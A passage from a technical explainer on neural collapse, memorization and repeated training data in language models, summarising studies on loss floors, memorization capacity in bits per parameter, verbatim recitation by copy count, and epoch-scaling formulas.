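This expression has exactly one minimum, which depends on y but not on the image, so all examples of a class move to the same point. Papyan and colleagues also proved that the symmetric arrangement is the best one for class means of limited length when a little random noise displaces the features. Once features have collapsed into this arrangement, the margin theorem implies the other two properties.

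### Why text seen once keeps the loss above zero

Everything so far assumes that each input has one right answer, but the next token in a text is usually uncertain. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) gives an example from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. More than half of its sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in about three quarters of these.

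Suppose for simplicity that there is only one alternative to the comma, and let m be the comma's lead over it. The expected loss is

0.75 ln(1 + e^(−m)) + 0.25 ln(1 + e^m)

It is lowest when the model gives the comma a probability of exactly 75%, which requires a lead of ln 3 = 1.10. The loss at that point is 0.56 nats, and no model can do better on new stories if these words are all it has to go on. The next table compares this with a context that a comma always follows:

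| Lead of the comma | Probability of a comma | Loss if a comma follows 3 times in 4 | Loss if a comma always follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.10 | 75% | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| 2.20 | 90% | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.26 | 0.007 |
| 17 | 99.999996% | 4.25 | 0.00000004 |

If a context has two possible continuations with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, the lowest possible average loss is 0.56, reached when the likelier continuation's logit is 1.10 higher than the other's. Doubling these logits raises the loss to 0.65. In single-pass training, each occurrence of the context is a new draw from the distribution, so on average the gradient reduces the gap between the logits whenever it exceeds 1.10. The loss can't approach zero, and nothing drives the weights to grow without limit. The constant E in the Chinchilla law estimates the average of these minimum losses over a whole corpus.

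Repeating a closed dataset removes the loss floor for most of the text. A language model's context is all the preceding text in the sequence, which is usually unique after a few dozen tokens. A unique context has the same continuation on every pass, so a network with enough capacity to tell these contexts apart can keep increasing that continuation's lead over the alternatives, as in the last column of the table. Only contexts that several texts share, such as the opening words of a story, keep their floor.

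In single-pass training, most long contexts are also unique, but the model has to predict each continuation before training on it. It can use only what it has learned from other contexts, so several continuations may remain plausible.

Repetition matters here only because text is ambiguous. The sum of two five-digit numbers has one right answer, so a network that has learned to add can keep increasing the correct answer's lead over the alternatives on new sums, not only on repeated ones. Some tokens in text are almost as predictable, such as the last part of a long word. A language model could reach very high leads on these tokens in a single pass while its average loss stays well above zero.

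Ambiguity also prevents full neural collapse. If each possible next token is a class, the feature vector for "Once upon a time" belongs to the comma's class three quarters of the time and to other classes otherwise. Because these classes share that vector, they can't all shrink to separate points. In the unconstrained features model, the best position for a context depends on the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so two contexts that both precede a comma stay apart unless their next-token probabilities match.

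### Partial collapse in small language models

Wu and Papyan tested how far language models move towards neural collapse despite ambiguity about the next token. They trained 230 transformers with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters on TinyStories for 1, 3 or 10 epochs. Each of the 29,233 tokens in the data is a class, made up of all the contexts that precede it. Uneven token frequencies and limited model width also made collapse harder. The symmetric arrangement needs at least 29,232 dimensions, but the widest models had 1,024.

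Larger models and models trained for longer came closer to neural collapse on some measures. Their variance within classes was smaller relative to the distances between class means, the means were spread more evenly in the available dimensions, and the models' predictions agreed more often with the nearest-mean rule. But the output weights did not line up with the class means, and the angles between the means became less equal by Wu and Papyan's measure. Stronger weight decay moved the models further towards collapse.

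The longest runs made only ten passes over the data, so they can't show whether a language model would collapse fully on the unique contexts of a closed dataset after hundreds of epochs.

### Unfinished collapse or stored context

The spread within classes shrank as models grew, which looked like collapse that might continue with more scale or training. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026), a single-author preprint, instead interprets the remaining variance as information about the context that the model needs for its predictions.

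Abrahao analyzed 14 trained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. He grouped tokens into ten categories by the similarity of their average features, then split the total variance of the features into three parts that add up to 100%:

| Source of variance | Share in 13 models | Share in GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Different contexts before the same token | 79% to 91% | 69% |
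| Different tokens in the same category | 4% to 13% | 4% |
| Different categories | 4% to 12% | 28% |

The first share was large in every model and showed no consistent trend with model size, whereas full collapse would reduce it to zero. These figures come from the second-to-last layer, but neural collapse concerns the last layer. They also come from Wikipedia text, though a sample from the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, gave similar results.

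The two studies partly disagree because they measure variance differently. For two tokens c and c′, with variances σ_c² and σ_c′² around their means, Wu and Papyan use

(σ_c² + σ_c′²) / (2‖μ_c − μ_c′‖⁴)

The fourth power in the denominator makes the measure depend on the scale of the features. If every feature vector doubles in length, the numerator grows fourfold and the denominator sixteenfold, so the measure falls by three quarters even though the relative spread hasn't changed. Wu and Papyan report that class means get longer with width and training, so some of the decline they found may come from this increase in scale.

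An earlier version of Abrahao's own study had this problem. It reported a 145-fold decline in this measure from the smallest to the largest Pythia model. The ratio of the models' feature dimensions accounts for a factor of 64, and the trend was flat or slightly reversed with a squared distance in the denominator. The TinyStories models might still show a decline on the corrected measure, since they are smaller and learn much simpler text.

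#### Why the average angle is uninformative

Another common measurement is the average cosine between centred class means. A value near −1/(K − 1) for K means looks like evidence of the symmetric arrangement. Abrahao shows that centring alone produces it. If v₁, …, v_K are the means after subtracting their average, they sum to zero, so

0 = ‖v₁ + … + v_K‖² = Σ_k ‖v_k‖² + Σ_(j≠k) v_j · v_k

If K vectors have the same length and sum to zero, their inner products over the K(K − 1) ordered pairs of different vectors add up to −K times the squared length. The average cosine is therefore exactly −1/(K − 1), whatever the vectors' individual directions.

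The average cosine between pairs of vectors can be misleading because different arrangements can have the same average. If two vectors point north and two point south, the six pairs have cosines of 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 and −1, which average −1/3. Vectors from the center of a regular tetrahedron to its four corners have the same average, but every pair has a cosine of −1/3, so only the spread of the cosines distinguishes the two arrangements.

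Papyan and colleagues measured this spread directly, so the identity doesn't affect their evidence from images. It does complicate the result on angles in TinyStories, because Wu and Papyan divided the spread of the cosines by their average, which centring keeps close to zero when there are thousands of classes. Their ratio can therefore rise because the average shrinks, even if the angles don't become less equal.

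#### How much the information argument proves

Abrahao supports his interpretation with a lower bound on the variance within a category. Take a category of two tokens, a and b, and let q be the probability that the model gives a when the choice is between these two. If q̄ is the average of q over contexts, then the features in that category have a variance D of at least

D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R²

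where I is the information that the context provides about the choice, and R limits the length of the difference between the two tokens' output weights. If the choice depends on the context, the features must vary, because the model computes its probabilities from them.

The bound is weaker than the preprint's title suggests, because it concerns variance within a category rather than within a token. Suppose tokens *a* and *b* belong to the same category, all contexts preceding *a* have one feature vector, and all contexts preceding *b* have another. The features would have collapsed by token, but the category would still have variance because the two vectors differ. This cannot happen in natural text, because the same context can precede either token.

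In the trained models, the variance between tokens in a category was larger where the context gave more information about the choice of token. The correlation was positive for all 16 combinations of model and grouping. Variance within tokens, the largest part of the total, showed no such relationship. The evidence that within-token variance stores context is therefore less direct, though the unconstrained features model would predict that it does for text with uncertain continuations.

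Pretraining also doesn't move steadily towards collapse. In saved versions of the Pythia models, the share of variance between categories rose from about 3% to a peak of 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps. It fell to about 6% between steps 4,000 and 32,000, then grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of six model sizes. The loss on held-out text kept falling throughout.

In a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, the share similarly fell from 20% after about 1 billion tokens to 8% after 21 billion, then rose to 11% after 4 trillion. Abrahao had set four criteria for this replication in advance, and the model met three. He has no explanation for why the share did not recover in Pythia-1B.

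### Whether collapse explains generalization

In Papyan and colleagues' experiments, test accuracy was usually higher at the end of training than when the training error first reached zero. Across 21 dataset-network pairs, the mean gain was 0.50 percentage points and the median was 0.35. More than half of the total gain came from one dataset, STL-10. Accuracy fell in three cases, and the largest drop was 2.7 points, for DenseNet on ImageNet.

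These gains are weak evidence that collapse itself helps. Papyan and colleagues chose each network's learning rate by its test error in the last epoch, which favours the last-epoch results. They also lowered the learning rate twice during training, which may account for some of the improvement. The networks also became more resistant to adversarial changes, small alterations designed to make a network misclassify an image, during the terminal phase, but a growing margin could explain this equally well.

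Neural collapse can't be sufficient for generalization. The unconstrained features model includes labels but no images, so it predicts the same collapse for a network that has fitted random labels and learned nothing that applies to new images. Good generalization doesn't require the terminal phase either, since the convolutional network that Nakkiran and colleagues trained on fresh images did well without ever fitting a training set.

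Wu and Papyan looked for a link that doesn't depend on model size or training length. They trained the same two-layer language model 21 times for one epoch, changing only the order of the data, and compared measures of collapse with validation loss:

| Measure | Share of variation in loss explained (R²) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the nearest-mean rule | 0.49 | 0.0001 |
| Even spread of class means | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
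| Alignment of output weights and class means | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Equal angles | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Low variance within classes | 0.19 | 0.0485 |
| Equal lengths | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Equal degree of alignment across classes | 0.00004 | 0.98 |

With seven tests, a strict correction for multiple comparisons requires a p-value below about 0.007, and only the top three measures meet that threshold. Low variance within classes, the property for which neural collapse is named, misses it. The correlations also do not establish the direction of causation, since better next-token prediction may itself cause the class means to separate more.

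## Memorization after one exposure and after thousands

Researchers use "memorization" for three things. A network can reach zero training error by storing the answers without learning any general pattern. A language model can recite a passage from its training data. It can also hold any information about a particular example beyond what the general pattern of the data explains. Each kind of memorization has its own measure and needs a different amount of repetition.

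### Fitting, reciting and holding information

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 with a random label on every image. A convolutional network with 1.65 million parameters fitted all 50,000 labels. It got 9.8% of test images right, which is chance for ten classes, whereas the same network trained on the true labels got 85.8%. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95% of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

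These experiments measure training accuracy, and high accuracy requires repetition. A network can't predict a random label better than chance before training on it, so in single-pass training its accuracy on each new batch would stay at chance. Zhang and colleagues found that the network began to fit the labels only after several passes through the training set.

Memorization in language models is usually measured by testing whether a model can reproduce its training text. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues gave a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checked whether its continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly. A model can sometimes produce a match without having memorized the passage, for example by continuing a list of consecutive numbers. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers gave the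 same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages correctly, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on them.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, instead measure memorization in bits. If a model gives a text the probability p, an efficient code based on that model needs −log₂ p bits for the text. Morris and colleagues compare the trained model with a reference model that represents the general pattern, such as a larger model trained on much more data. The information memorized about a text x is

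log₂( max(p̂(x), p(x)) / p(x) )

where p̂ is the probability from the trained model and p the probability from the reference model. This is the number of bits the trained model saves. The answer to "What is 2^100?" counts as memorized only to the extent that the reference model can't already produce it.

A model can memorize a lot of information about a passage without being able to recite it. Suppose the reference model needs 3 bits per token to encode a 50-token passage, or 150 bits, and the trained model needs 100. The trained model has memorized 50 bits, but its probability of producing the passage when sampling is only 2^(−100). To raise that probability to about 1 in 1,000, it would have to memorize 140 of the 150 bits, leaving 10. In some of Morris and colleagues' experiments, a test based on loss separated training text from unseen text with an F1 score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance,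 even though the model could recite none of the training text.

### How many bits a network can hold

To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style models on random strings, which have no general pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the dataset grew, the amount of information the models memorized rose and then levelled off at a limit roughly proportional to the number of parameters. This limit averaged 3.5 bits per parameter in 16-bit precision and 3.8 in 32-bit precision. Morris and colleagues use 3.6 as their general estimate.

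That estimate comes from training with heavy repetition. Each model trained for a million steps on batches of 2,048 strings. A model with 235,000 parameters can store only about 1,300 strings, so it could go through a dataset of that size about 1.6 million times. One model reached only about 81% of its limit on 4 million strings (about 500 passes at these settings) and about 54% on 8 million (about 250 passes). Morris and colleagues expected it to store more with further training. The estimate therefore describes how much a network can hold after enough passes, and a single pass may fill much less of that capacity.

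A small experiment by Barron and White illustrates how a network's capacity can limit the number of facts it memorizes. They trained transformers on 50 sentences of the form "Capital of X is Y". A network with 1,930 parameters recalled 8% of the capitals, and one with 6,220 recalled all of them.

When Morris and colleagues switched from random strings to web text, the models again stored individual sequences until they ran out of capacity. With larger datasets, the models memorized less and their loss on unseen text began to fall. This may be because a network that can't store every example separately has to use the same weights for what the examples have in common.

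Morris and colleagues call this change "grokking", but they compare models trained on datasets of different sizes, whereas grokking as defined earlier is a delay within one training run. A network can also generalize before its capacity is full, as the addition network did.

### Spare room and overflowing data

The addition network has 226,000 parameters, which can hold about 810,000 bits at 3.6 bits each. Its 3,830 training answers take log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits each, or 26,000 bits in total, so the network has about 31 times the capacity needed to store them.

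For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the same estimate gives a capacity of 25 billion bits. The amount of information in its training data depends on how predictable the text is. If a good reference model encodes the text at 3 bits per token, a loss of 2.1 nats, then 0.85 to 5.5 trillion unique tokens contain 2.6 to 16.5 trillion bits.

| | Modular addition | Olmo 3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
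| Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | 810,000 bits | 25 billion bits |
| Information in the training set | 26,000 bits | 2.6 to 16.5 trillion bits |
| Capacity divided by information | 31 | 0.0015 to 0.01 |

The training data contain roughly 100 to 650 times as much information as Olmo can store. Spread evenly over the data, its capacity would be 0.2 to 1.5 bits per 50-token passage, but reciting one takes about 140 bits. Less than this is available for memorizing passages, because the same weights also have to store what the model has learned about language in general.

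The addition network's spare capacity depends on how one measures capacity. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports only 0.785 bits per parameter for two-layer transformers trained on modular arithmetic problems with random answers. These networks learned one answer per input, whereas those of Morris and colleagues learned to predict every token in a string, which may explain part of the difference. Even at the lower figure, the addition network has about seven times the capacity it needs.

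Spare capacity alone doesn't produce grokking. Song and Ye trained networks of many sizes on half of the modular division table. Small networks often generalized without delay, even when their estimated capacity exceeded the information in the training set. Only larger networks consistently showed the delay.

They explain this by comparing how quickly networks memorize and generalize. For each network size, they measured how many epochs it took to fit random answers containing as much information as the training set, and how many it took to generalize on division with the correct answers. Larger networks did both in fewer epochs, but the time to memorize fell more steeply. Across ten primes, the size at which memorizing became faster than generalizing had a 0.988 correlation with the size at which consistent grokking began, although it was typically about 48% larger.

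The time to memorize depended on f, the share of the network's capacity that the answers would occupy:

epochs to memorize ≈ 12.07 e^(11.1f)

That is about 37 epochs when the answers would fill a tenth of the capacity and 3,100 when they would fill half. The formula was fitted to small networks and may not hold elsewhere, but it does show that a network can need many passes to store a dataset that fits within its capacity.

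Song and Ye's account also suggests another reading of Barron and White's arithmetic experiment. The smallest network, the only one to answer the missing sums, may have had enough capacity to store its training set but memorized too slowly. At the lower estimate of capacity, its 1,460 parameters would hold about 1,150 bits, and 196 answers chosen from 28 possible values contain about 940 bits. However, that estimate may not apply to such a small network.

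### Recitation and the number of copies

A language model can't store its whole training set, but it can devote more capacity to some passages than others. Carlini and colleagues studied how duplication affects this in the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection. For each passage length, they drew groups of 1,000 passages that occurred between 2 and about 900 times.

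The models rarely recited passages with only a few copies, and the share they recited grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies. It also rose by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. Longer prompts helped too. The largest model recited 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. (These percentages describe a sample that deliberately overrepresents duplicated text. In the Pile as a whole, Carlini and colleagues estimate that the same model has memorized at least 1%.)

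Heavily duplicated text, such as boilerplate, may be easy to predict anyway, so natural copy counts can't isolate the effect of repetition. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) assigned copy counts at random, so differences in memorization have to come from the copies. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

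For Wikipedia passages, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had a detectably lower loss after 4 copies, but a difference in verbatim recitation began to appear only at 16 copies. With 16 copies of a made-up biography, an attacker who knew most of the details could infer a missing one with nearly 100% accuracy, while an attacker who knew only the name did much worse.

Models also memorize from paraphrases, which R excludes. When Wei and colleagues inserted different paraphrases of each biography instead of identical copies, the models could supply the personal details. At high counts, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases recalled the details better from the name alone than the one trained on identical copies.

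### What one exposure leaves

A single exposure has a measurable effect. The models that Wei and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens answered test questions from three benchmarks more accurately if the question and its answer had appeared once in training. The gain mostly didn't extend to unseen questions from the same benchmarks, so the models had evidently retained something about the particular items rather than improved at the task.

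*Train Smarter, Not Longer* measures how fast such traces fade in a 100-million-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, without repetition and at a constant learning rate. At several points in training, the paper compares the model's loss on earlier training text with its loss on unseen text. The advantage on earlier text was largest about 0.15 billion tokens after the model trained on it, and had mostly disappeared after 1 to 5 billion. The advantage followed the same curve whether the model had trained on 20 billion tokens or 500 billion.

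Fading helps explain why recitation depends on more than the number of copies. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the same number of copies had less effect in 500 billion tokens than in 100 billion. When all the copies came in the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model hadn't memorized the inserted text, although saved versions from earlier in the run had. When they all came in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they were spread over the whole run.

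A simple calculation shows how spacing could matter. Suppose each exposure adds one unit of memory, which then decays by a factor of e every 2 billion tokens. With evenly spaced copies, the level just after an exposure settles at

1 / (1 − e^(−s/2))

where s is the spacing in billions of tokens.

| Copies | Training tokens | Spacing (billion tokens) | Memory after the last copy |
|---|---|---|---|
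| 256 | 100 billion | 0.39 | 5.6 |
| 256 | 500 billion | 1.95 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 100 billion | 6.25 | 1.05 |

The first two rows match the observed effect of a larger corpus. The third doesn't, since 16 copies would leave hardly more of a trace than one, yet the 8-billion-parameter model already recited some text verbatim at that count. Large models may forget more slowly than the 100-million-parameter model, or a faint trace of one exposure may make the next more effective. Such a trace could easily fail to show up in the average loss over ordinary text.

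### Natural copies of ordinary sentences

Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, looked for traces of exposure to sentences repeated about as often as text is in real corpora. The training data of the OLMo-2 and Pythia models are public, and a search index gives the exact number of times a sentence appears in each corpus. Most of the sentences came from the middle of six well-known novels. Nik Khah compared them mainly with versions that had one word changed and appeared nowhere in the corpus.

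A sentence from the training data should have a lower loss than a sentence that isn't in it. The table shows how often this was true for random pairs, using the 1-billion OLMo-2 model:

| Copies in the training data | Share of pairs with the expected order |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 66% |
| 10 to 99 | 59% |
| 100 to 999 | 57% |
| Famous lines, median about 1,200 | 83% |

The share doesn't rise between 1 and 999 copies. It is modestly above chance, probably because the author's word fits better than the edited one rather than because the models remember it. The original wording had a loss about 0.4 nats per token lower than the edited version, and this gap was about the same whether the original had occurred once or a hundred times.

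The same sentence can be common in one corpus and rare in the other, so Nik Khah also compared its loss in two models of similar size, one from each family. This removes most of the effect of how easy the sentence is to predict. Among sentences from the same novel, the model with more exposures to a sentence tended to have the lower loss on it, but the rank correlation was only −0.08 for the 7-billion-parameter models, which is statistically significant, and −0.07 for the 13-billion-parameter models, which is not. Exposure explained less than 1% of the variation.

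These results seem to conflict with those of Wei and colleagues, who found an effect on loss after four copies. Dilution may explain much of the difference. Four copies in 100 billion tokens is the same frequency as 160 in 4 trillion, about the size of OLMo-2's training run. Wei and colleagues also inserted longer texts and assigned the counts at random, which makes a small average effect easier to detect. The index also misses copies with different punctuation or line breaks, so it undercounts natural copies by varying amounts.

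The higher score for famous lines is hard to interpret because it comes from only twelve lines, and they are famous in both corpora. People also quote, discuss and parody them. Above about a thousand copies, Nik Khah could no longer separate the effect of the number of exposures from the other effects of fame.

### Whole books in open models

The clearest cases of memorization come from popular books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. Starting every ten characters in each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

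By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, had memorized about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. For 43% of the book, the probability was at least 50%. Cooper and colleagues also got the model to generate nearly the entire book starting from only "Mr. and Mrs. D", with a similarity of 0.992 to the original. They searched for high-probability continuations and, because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, inserted the chapter headings themselves.

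The book's predictability can't explain these figures. In a novel published after the model was trained, only the copyright notice and popular quotations had a probability of at least one in a quadrillion.

The same model had memorized far less of most other books than of *Harry Potter*. At a threshold of 1%, it had memorized less than 0.4% of the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*. It could recite only about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data. Even with an average this low, the model could have memorized a few books completely.

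Large models have enough capacity to store individual books. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, or 2.2 million bits uncompressed at 8 bits per character. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model can store about 250 billion bits, so the novel would take up less than 0.001% of that capacity.

The memorized books more likely differ from the others in how many times the models saw them. *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* are both in Books3, so passes over that collection alone can't easily explain the contrast. Cooper and colleagues suspect that additional copies of the memorized books came from other sources. Their evidence is most direct for individual passages. The seven largest models all memorized the same two regions of *Beloved*, which contain quotations found in many places on the web.

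Wei and colleagues' results support this explanation. When they inserted passages from popular and unpopular books equally often, the 1-billion-parameter model memorized both about equally well, and the 8-billion-parameter model memorized the popular ones only slightly better. Popular books therefore seem to be memorized more mainly because the training data contains more copies of them.

No one outside Meta knows how often the text of *Harry Potter* occurred in Llama's training data, but the inserted passages allow an order-of-magnitude estimate. The 8-billion-parameter model began reciting passages at about 16 copies in 100 billion tokens. At the same frequency, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would contain about 2,400 copies. The true number could be much lower, because a 70-billion-parameter model memorizes more readily and copies seen late in training have more effect. The model still probably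 trained on the most memorized passages hundreds of times, including quotations and partial copies.

### Stored datasets and stored passages

Models can store an entire training set of text, not just of arithmetic. When Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models on very small collections of web text, the models could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. Models trained on large collections without duplicates reproduced training text no more often than unseen text, which suggests that they could predict the matching passages without having memorized them.

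Olmo 3 couldn't store its whole training set however many passes it made, because the data exceed its capacity at least a hundredfold. The addition network differs in kind, since it can answer every training example from memory. The difference comes from the amount of data per parameter, although even a network with enough capacity needs repetition to memorize its training set.

During grokking, weight decay could remove the addition network's stored answers because the rotation algorithm had made them redundant. No comparable rule generates the sentences of *Harry Potter*, so a language model that predicts them exactly has to store the specific words. Later training can overwrite those words, as it did with the texts that Wei and colleagues inserted early, but the model then gets worse at predicting the passage.

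For individual passages, one exposure and thousands seem to differ more in degree than in kind. A model retains more information about a passage when the model is larger and when the copies are more numerous, closer together and more recent. The amount ranges from a trace detectable only by averaging over many texts to enough for word-for-word recitation. Even in nominally single-pass training, a few books can be heavily repeated, and a corpus-wide average of R will not show which ones.

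## From a second pass to overfitting in language models

Repetition also affects how well a language model predicts text outside its training data. A second pass over a corpus usually lowers the loss on new text almost as much as fresh data would, but sixteen passes over a very small corpus can leave the model worse than a single pass did. Between these cases, the effect depends on the number of passes, the amount of unique text, model size and how the repeats are arranged.

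### The four-epoch rule

The best-known rule of thumb, from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023), is that training on repeated data for up to about four epochs is nearly as good as training on fresh data. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the 2023 results as showing that repetition did negligible harm up to about four epochs, brought meaningful gains up to about 16, and brought none beyond 40.

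Muennighoff and colleagues turned this into a formula by replacing D in the Chinchilla law with a smaller quantity, the *effective data*:

D̂ = U(1 + R*(1 − e^(−(R − 1)/R*)))

The constant R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the formula to Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs and got an R* of 23.8. With that value, four epochs count as 3.8 epochs of fresh text, 16 epochs as 12.1, and 40 epochs as 20.2. The total cannot exceed 24.8 epochs of fresh text, however many times the data is repeated.

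This formula describes diminishing returns but not overfitting. Adding epochs never reduces effective data, so the predicted loss can level off but never rise, but the loss in real runs does rise. A longer version of the formula also discounts surplus parameters. Lovelace and colleagues found that this version still underestimated the loss at high epoch counts, especially for models large relative to their data.

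### What a repeated token is worth

Researchers have judged repetition against two baselines, and the same run can look good against one and bad against the other. One baseline is a single epoch on the same U tokens, which is the right comparison for someone who has run out of text and is deciding whether to keep training. Someone who could still collect more text should instead compare with a single pass over D fresh tokens, which takes the same amount of computation, to see how much worse the model is when trained on repeated text.

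Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured both. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters on web text, for 1 to 16 epochs and with 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter. For each repeated run, they found the amount of fresh text, U_eq, that would give the same loss in one epoch. The value of a repeated token is then

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

η equals 1 if repeated tokens are as good as fresh ones and 0 if they add nothing. For example, a 59-million-parameter model that made two passes over 25 billion tokens did as well as it would have with one pass over about 46.2 billion. The second pass was worth about 21.2 billion fresh tokens, so η is about 0.85. This estimate is imprecise because the loss changes very slowly at such large budgets. Shifting the measured loss by 0.002 bits per byte would change η to 0.63 or 1.12, depending on the direction.

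In the main experiments, the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one at every budget. Later epochs lost value fastest when there was little data per parameter. At 300 tokens per parameter, the average value of a repeated token was still about 0.65 after eight epochs, but at 5 tokens per parameter it was zero or less. A negative value means the extra epochs did harm. Of the 80 repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with one epoch on the same text, 21 ended with a higher loss than that single epoch, which no formula based on effective data can produce.

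Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens keep more of their value when a model trains on more tokens per parameter. Qin and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion by working backwards from a fitted formula. Chai and Xiong consider that method unreliable because small errors in the fit produce large errors in η. But the studies also differed in weight decay, which Qin and colleagues tuned for each run and Chai and Xiong did not use.

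### The cost compared with fresh text

Measured against fresh data at equal compute, the extra loss in Chai and Xiong's runs followed a simple formula:

ΔL = 0.0203 z^1.07, where z = (R − 1)N/U

The variable z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. N here includes the embeddings, the parameters that represent individual tokens. The formula gives the loss in bits per byte, a unit that doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens.

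A model with 300 million parameters that trains for 4 epochs on 6 billion unique tokens has z = 3 × 0.3/6 = 0.15. Repetition therefore raises its loss by about 0.003 bits per byte, close to the smallest difference that the experiments could detect. With D fixed, this increase grows quickly with the number of epochs, because each added epoch also means less unique text. Going from 4 epochs to 8 with the same 24 billion training tokens would make the increase about five times as large.

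Chai and Xiong also define a *critical epoch count*, at which repeated tokens are worth on average half as much as fresh ones:

R_c ≈ 2.7 (D/N)^0.24

In this formula, N excludes embedding parameters. Ignoring that difference, the example has 80 training tokens per parameter and a critical count of about 7.7, so four epochs are well below it. Adding epochs raises D, which raises the critical count, so on the same 6 billion tokens the model would reach it at about 9.5 epochs. By then the last epoch contributes less than half as much as an epoch of fresh data, because η is an average over all the repeats.

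The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model has a z of at most about 0.05, even if every text in its training mix appeared seven times. If the formula holds at that size, the repetition raised its loss by less than 0.001 bits per byte.

Modular addition is at the other extreme, with a z of about 2.4 million. The largest z in the fitted runs was about 100. Extending the formula to the addition network would give an extra loss of more than 100,000 bits per byte, though guessing at random among all 256 possible bytes gives a loss of only 8 bits per byte. But the network learned to add correctly after about 10,000 epochs. The formula doesn't describe what happens between a z of 100 and a z of 2 million.

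### Whether larger models overfit sooner

Several studies have reported that larger models tolerate less repetition. Chai and Xiong show that this depends on whether the larger model gets more text. They trained models of different sizes on the same 1 billion unique tokens and estimated where the loss was lowest:

| Parameters | Epochs at the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 127 million | 15.3 |
| 252 million | 7.9 |
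| 511 million | 5.8 |
| 1 billion | 4.1 |
| 2 billion | 3.6 |

Models with 14 million to 59 million parameters showed no clear rise in loss even after 64 epochs. When Chai and Xiong instead gave each model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 across models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

Both results follow from z. On a fixed corpus, z grows in proportion to model size, but it hardly changes if the corpus grows too. Four epochs is therefore a reasonable rule for models whose data grow with their size. For a 2-billion-parameter model with 1 billion tokens of text, four epochs is already slightly too many.

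How quickly a model overfits also depends on the type of text. After 16 epochs on 200 million unique tokens, a 59-million-parameter model trained on program code had a loss 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while the loss of a model of the same size trained on books had not begun to rise. Across seven sources, models overfit faster on more predictable text.

### Adding a penalty for overfitting

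Lovelace and colleagues model repetition differently. They keep the Chinchilla law, count every repeated token as if it were fresh, and add a penalty for overfitting. The simplest version of the penalty is

P(R − 1)N/U

which is a constant times z. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, P was about 0.023 nats per token. If a token averages four bytes, Chai and Xiong's formula gives more than twice that cost at z = 1. Their lack of weight decay would push the difference in this direction, but the two studies also used different corpora and optimizers.

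A version with four constants fitted better:

P(R − 1)^δ (N/U^γ)^κ

The exponent δ came to about 1.7, so each further epoch does more damage than the one before. Meanwhile, the part of the loss that comes from having too little data, B/D^β, keeps falling. The published constants show how the two combine for a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens:

| Epochs | Loss from too little data | Overfitting penalty | Sum |
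|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.406 | 0 | 1.406 |
| 2 | 1.046 | 0.005 | 1.051 |
| 4 | 0.777 | 0.033 | 0.810 |
| 8 | 0.578 | 0.135 | 0.713 |
| 16 | 0.430 | 0.484 | 0.914 |

The sum is lowest at about eight epochs. The model is still learning from the repeated tokens at that point, since the loss from too little data continues to fall. Further training makes the model worse because the penalty grows faster than this loss falls.

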